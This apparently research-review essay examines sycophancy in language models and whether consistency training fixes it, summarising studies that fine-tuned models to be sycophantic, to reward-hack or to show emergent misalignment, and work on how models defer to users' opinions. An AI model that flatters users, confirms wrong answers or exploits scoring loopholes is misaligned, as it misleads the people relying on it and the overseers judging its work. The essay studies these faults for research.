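Even without knowing the right answers, developers can use a model's contradictions to estimate its minimum error rate. If exactly one roommate is at fault and a model clears both, one of its two verdicts is wrong. A model that contradicts itself on 40% of such disputes must therefore be wrong in at least 20% of its verdicts. But a model that never contradicts itself could still be wrong every time.

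Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, go further and argue that internal coherence has to come before alignment with human values. They asked three small models several versions of the same moral question within one school of ethics, such as utilitarianism, and translated the replies into formal logic to look for contradictions. In the worst scenarios, the contradiction rate reached 78%. Some differences between replies may have been justified, because the versions raised slightly different moral tensions. Their argument is a good reason to treat consistency as necessary, but it is not sufficient, because the weak model above would be perfectly consistent after training.

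### Training models that are already sycophantic

In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, David Africa and Arathi Mani of the UK AI Security Institute tested seven consistency methods on 108 models that they had trained to misbehave. To make models sycophantic, they fine-tuned them on about 20 greatest-common-divisor problems in which the user proposed a correct answer and the model confirmed it. The models learned to confirm wrong answers too, and did so 77.6% of the time on average.

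Other models learned reward hacking, or exploiting loopholes in how a task is scored. A third group gave risky financial advice and then behaved badly in other areas too, a pattern called emergent misalignment. The last group rated restaurant reviews by whether they mentioned "ambiance". The table shows how activation consistency training and bias-augmented training changed the rate of each fault, in percentage points.

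| Fault | Activation consistency | Bias-augmented |
|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking | −55.2 | −48.5 |
| Emergent misalignment | −17.2 | −17.5 |
| Rating by "ambiance" | +9.5 | −13.2 |
| Sycophancy | +18.8 | +10.0 |

Activation training reduced sycophancy in only two of 20 runs. Bias-augmented training reduced it in seven of 20, which is not significantly different from an even split (*p* = .26).

Africa and Mani suggest that consistency training weakens faults that vary from one answer to the next and strengthens those that stay the same. Their reward-hacking models cheated in many ways, while their sycophantic models followed a rigid template of validation and praise.

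Africa and Mani also explain why Irpan and colleagues found the opposite. Irpan and colleagues trained ordinary models whose answers to clean prompts were usually free of sycophancy, so copying those answers spread good behavior. Africa and Mani's models were sycophantic from the start, and they say the models' answers to clean prompts were often sycophantic too. As with the weak model, training then copies bad answers.

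However, that explanation doesn't fit the paper's example. The clean prompt asks for the greatest common divisor of 56 and 21, and the wrapped prompt adds the user's wrong guess of 14. The clean prompt contains no opinion to agree with, so matching the model's response to it should have taught the model to work out the answer.

Damage to the models may be part of the explanation. After activation and bias-augmented training, they averaged 28% and 26% on a four-option multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where guessing would score 25%. Models trained with the other five methods averaged about 52%. A model that can no longer calculate a divisor has little basis for rejecting the user's guess. It may also be too impaired to exploit a loophole, which could explain some of the large drop in reward hacking.

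The other five methods have a model generate its own training answers, then score, filter or revise them. Their average effects on sycophancy ranged from −1.7 to +7.8 points. On average, they raised sycophancy by 19.8 points in the pretrained-only version of Llama 3.1 8B, but lowered it by 0.2 points in the instruction-tuned version. The second result is reassuring for developers who start from a finished chatbot, but this comparison left out activation and bias-augmented training, the two methods most relevant to ownership.

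As a control, Africa and Mani trained models on their own single most likely answers, with no scoring or selection. Sycophancy fell by only 0.7 points, which suggests that training a model on its own answers is fairly harmless and that selection causes the harm. They prove that picking the highest-scoring of several answers makes a fault more common whenever higher-scoring answers are more likely to contain it. For example, suppose half of a model's answers score high, and 80% of those are sycophantic, compared with 60% of the low-scoring half. A random answer is sycophantic 70% of the time. The highest-scoring of three answers comes from the high-scoring half seven times in eight, so it is sycophantic 77.5% of the time.

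Their measurements don't support this explanation well, though. Sycophancy hardly varied with an answer's score, so selecting by score should have made little difference. Only one of the five methods raised sycophancy significantly more than the control, and most of the five also sampled answers more randomly. The cause of the increase remains unclear.

Africa and Mani advise reducing sycophancy before consistency training and testing for it again afterward, which is sound whatever the cause. In the roommate case, developers could have people who know both sides review a sample of the model's blinded verdicts before using any as training targets. If the model is routinely unfair to people who soak their pans, training it to repeat those verdicts to A and B will only make it more consistently unfair.

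### More decisive but no more independent

*Consistency Is Not Validity*, an October 2026 paper from Google DeepMind, tested whether a model that learns to argue well also learns to judge well. After training, the model was less sensitive to the order of options but still sided with both narrators of a conflict about as often as before. The details of the training help explain both results.

The researchers took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that no action in any of them could satisfy both duties. A small Gemma 4 model wrote eight arguments about a dilemma from the standpoint of an assigned ethical theory. The same model then compared every pair of arguments in both orders, and training rewarded the arguments it preferred. The reward did not depend on whether an argument reached the right verdict.

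After training, the model sounded more certain. It used words such as "must" and "should" more often, and the share of its advice that was indirect fell from 25.5% to 6.2%. But its accuracy at choosing the moral of a fable, the only test with a reference answer, fell from 56.5% to 53.4%. Its new stability also didn't extend to judging arguments written by people. Swapping the order of the arguments changed its preference 38.5% of the time, up from 29.9% before training.

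The researchers suggest that a model rewarded for reaching verdicts will use the most readily available premise, which is usually the user's. If A says that B "never cleans", the model can reach a firm verdict faster by accepting the claim than by questioning it. Their experiment with examples in the prompt fits this explanation. The four chosen examples made the untrained model more direct and less likely to side with both narrators, but they also raised the rate at which it accepted the user's framing from 5.2% to 29.0%.

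The result comes from one small model, trained once in each configuration, although two variants of the training gave a similar pattern. The reward also didn't compare verdicts across orders, so this wasn't consistency training in the strict sense. The result is better evidence against treating stability under one change as a sign of stability under another, or of good judgment.

### What a choice of frame reveals

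Invariance also assumes that the framing is irrelevant. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman considered it basic to rational choice that equivalent descriptions of a problem should lead to the same decision. People violate this rule when they rate beef labeled "75% lean" more highly than the same beef labeled "25% fat".

Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, questioned whether such descriptions are equivalent in the way that matters. Two frames are logically equivalent if each implies the other, but they are information equivalent only if a listener can learn nothing relevant from the speaker's choice between them. *Framing Effects*, an encyclopedia entry by the same two psychologists, gives the example of a research team with a fixed record of successes and failures. People are more likely to mention the success rate of a team that generally impresses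 them, so a listener who hears about successes has some reason to think well of the team. Similarly, Holmes, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe the view that "75% lean" implies that ground beef is typically less than 75% lean.

A first-person story is also evidence, because the teller chose what to include. Suppose A and B are equally likely to be right before anyone speaks, and A's account makes A look good 95% of the time when A is right and 70% of the time when A is wrong. A flattering account from A then multiplies the odds that A is right by 0.95/0.70, or about 1.36, which brings the probability to 58%. A neutral neighbor's account might make A look good 90% of the time when A is right but only 20% of the time when A is wrong. The same flattering account from the neighbor would bring the probability to 82%.

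In this example, a model should be less confident in A's case when A tells the story than when the neighbor does, so it would be a mistake to insist on the same answer. If developers rewrote A's account as a neutral report and used it as the clean prompt in training, the model would learn to be 82% confident in A's case after hearing only A's side.

Developers can avoid this by stating in the clean prompt who told the story, but not that this person is the user. The prompt could read "Person D gave this account of a quarrel with Person Q, who has not been heard." This wording still makes clear that the story is one-sided.

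The example also shows how large an ownership gap one-sided evidence can justify. If B's account is equally flattering to B, the probability that A is right is 42% after hearing only B and 58% after hearing only A, so the model's confidence should differ by 16 points. That difference is no longer justified when the prompt contains both accounts in full, as in Christian and Mazor's disputes. There, "my side" indicates at most that the user has an interest in the outcome, which is a reason to be cautious about the user's account rather than to favor it.

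### A user's belief as evidence

A user's opinion may be evidence about the right answer. Suppose a model gives one of two possible answers a 70% chance, and the user prefers the other. If people in the user's position are right 80% of the time, Bayes' rule divides the odds on the model's answer by four, from 7:3 to 7:12, and its probability falls to 37%. If such people are right only half the time, the model should stay at 70%. The calculation depends on how reliable the person is, not on whether that person is the user.

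Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, tested whether models behave like this. They gave Claude Opus 5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6 multiple-choice questions along with a claim that a wrong answer was correct, and varied who made the claim. The models followed an expert or a reference work far more often than they followed the user. They also followed a source more often when the prompt gave it a better accuracy record. When the user and a reliable source backed different wrong answers, the models that changed their minds usually sided with the source. By contrast, the small models tested in 2025 followed beginners almost as readily as professors.

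Ownership still had some effect, since the models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than from a neutral third party. Telling them that only a private grader would see the answer made little difference. They therefore don't seem to be adjusting their answers to please someone who is watching, although training on users' approval could have taught them to defer to users even when no user will see the answer.

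If sycophancy is partly an excess of something useful, reducing it may also reduce the useful behavior. Shapira and colleagues measured how often models changed their answers in response to suggestions, half of which would have been improvements. Opus 5 adopted the user's suggestion 21% of the time and a trustworthy source's 27% of the time, compared with 78% and 98% for Sonnet 5. Opus looks much less sycophantic, but the gap between its two rates was also smaller, at 6 points compared with Sonnet's 20. Prompts that warned models against deferring to the user also made them less likely to accept corrections from reliable sources.

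Sycophancy and openness to correction seem to be linked in the models' parameters as well as in their behavior. In two smaller models, the researchers found 1,000 parameters, out of billions, that supported sycophantic answers, and set them to zero. Sycophancy fell and general performance barely changed, but the models also accepted fewer corrections from experts, reference works and tools. A separate search for parameters that support updating from reliable sources found about a third of the same ones.

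These were factual questions. Shapira and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the same mechanism makes models validate users' personal judgments too readily. Training a model to be fair to both roommates may therefore not make it ignore good evidence, but developers would have to check.

Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, offer a way to separate the evidence an opinion provides from the effect of whose opinion it is. They asked models for probabilities about moral judgments, cultural norms and how conversations would end. Each prompt contained no opinion, the opinion of a named third party, or the same opinion introduced with "I believe". In GPT-4o mini, the third party's opinion raised support for an outcome by 0.323 log-odds, and attributing it to the user added another 0.075. In Llama 3.2 3B, the third party's opinion had almost no effect (−0.079), while attributing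 it to the user added 0.624. A test that compared only "no opinion" with "I believe" would have misclassified most of GPT-4o mini's response to the opinion as favoritism toward the user.

Atwell and colleagues also trained a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to keep its probabilities consistent with Bayes' rule rather than to ignore opinions. The extra effect of the user fell from 1.163 to 0.120 log-odds, while the effect of a third party rose from −0.042 to 0.657. The model responded more similarly to users and other people after training, but both still influenced it heavily. We can't tell whether that influence was excessive, because the Bayesian standard in *BASIL* uses the other evidence in the prompt and gives the opinion no weight.

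How to interpret any single measure of deference depends on how much a model should respond to an opinion. *Pander Score* (2026) plots a model's expressed confidence in a claim against the confidence implied by the user's wording, and takes the slope. A slope of zero means the model's confidence doesn't change with the user's, and a negative slope means the model becomes less confident as the user becomes more confident. Zero is the right target if confident users are no more likely to be correct than hesitant ones. On subjects where people can usually tell whether they know something, a small positive slope would be more accurate.

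Even then, letting the user's opinion into the answer can make the user overconfident. Suppose a user is 80% sure of something, and the model, knowing nothing about it, adopts the user's 80%. If the user takes the reply as independent confirmation, their odds go from 4:1 to 16:1, and they become 94% sure even though neither has any new evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) describes a similar problem, in which a chatbot offers examples chosen to fit the user's hypothesis. A perfectly rational user who believes the examples are a fair sample will grow more confident without getting closer to the truth.

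The model can use the opinion and avoid the trap by reporting the two separately. It might tell a mechanic, "The manual points to the pump, but you've heard the engine and I haven't, so your guess about the valve may well be better."

### Duties and preferences that belong to one person

Philosophers distinguish agent-neutral reasons, which apply to everyone, from agent-relative reasons, which apply only to particular people. Everyone has a reason to help someone in danger, but A has a special reason to keep A's own promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reasons for Action* describes three main ways of drawing this distinction, which don't always agree. The simple version is enough for the roommates' case.

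Suppose A has promised to wash all the pans on Tuesdays. If A asks on a Tuesday, "Should I wash this pan?", the answer is yes. If a dinner guest asks the same question, the answer is probably no. A model trained to give both the same reply would be wrong.

This is less of a problem for invariance than it appears, because A and the guest are asking different questions. The duty is A's, but "Should A wash this pan?" has the same answer whether A, B or the guest asks it. So when somebody else asks, the model should change "you" to "A" and keep the verdict, as it should in a dispute about fault. Loyalty works the same way. A's friend may owe it to A to listen sympathetically when a stranger doesn't, but that affects how the friend should treat A, not whether A is right about the pan.

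Preferences are harder because people often leave them out. Whether a user should take a job with a long commute depends partly on how much they mind driving. If the prompt says that they hate it, a model should give the same recommendation for "me" and for "a friend who hates driving". But a third-person rewrite that drops this detail as irrelevant would change the problem. Without it, the model might recommend what suits most people, as some human advisers do.

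### Which features should change the answer

These cases call for a weaker condition than the one at the start. With *f*(*x*, *o*) again the verdict on case *x* with owner *o*, let *e*(*o*) be everything relevant that the owner's identity reveals, including what they are likely to know or omit, what they have promised and what they want. The condition is then

*f*(*x*, *o*) = *f*(*x*, *o′*) whenever *e*(*o*) = *e*(*o′*).

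If the prompt already contains all of that information, the owner's identity adds nothing, so full invariance applies. The table sorts some common prompt features by what they should affect.

| Feature | What it should change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Being a party to the dispute, with both accounts complete | Not the verdict | Soaking a pan overnight is equally acceptable whether A or B asks |
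| Certainty without grounds | Not the verdict | "I'm positive B is wrong" adds nothing about the pan |
| Telling only one side | Confidence in the verdict | A doesn't mention why B left the pan |
| Relevant knowledge | The verdict | B sells cookware and says this pan needs to soak |
| A promise | The verdict on what that person should do | A agreed to wash up on Tuesdays |
| A preference | The recommendation | A would rather buy a second pan than argue |
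| Distress | Tone | A is writing after a sleepless night |

Some features belong in more than one row. Distress usually calls only for a kinder reply, but if A says they are afraid of B, the fear may be evidence of a more serious problem than the dirty dishes, and the model should ask about it.

Wording can be just as ambiguous. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's experiments, models blamed a narrator more often when the narrator insisted on having done nothing wrong. Whether this is a bias depends on whether people who defend themselves are more often at fault. Researchers could find out by collecting disputes in which both parties have given an account and independent readers have judged the facts. Models should then give self-defense as much weight as the data support, or none if it doesn't predict fault, and they should give it the same weight when the story is about two strangers.

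Training data should cover both kinds of case. In some pairs, the verdict must stay the same when the owner changes, and a model that always favored the user would fail these. Developers could also include pairs in which the verdict must change, such as a story that flatters A, told once by A and once by a neutral neighbor, which a model that ignored ownership would fail.
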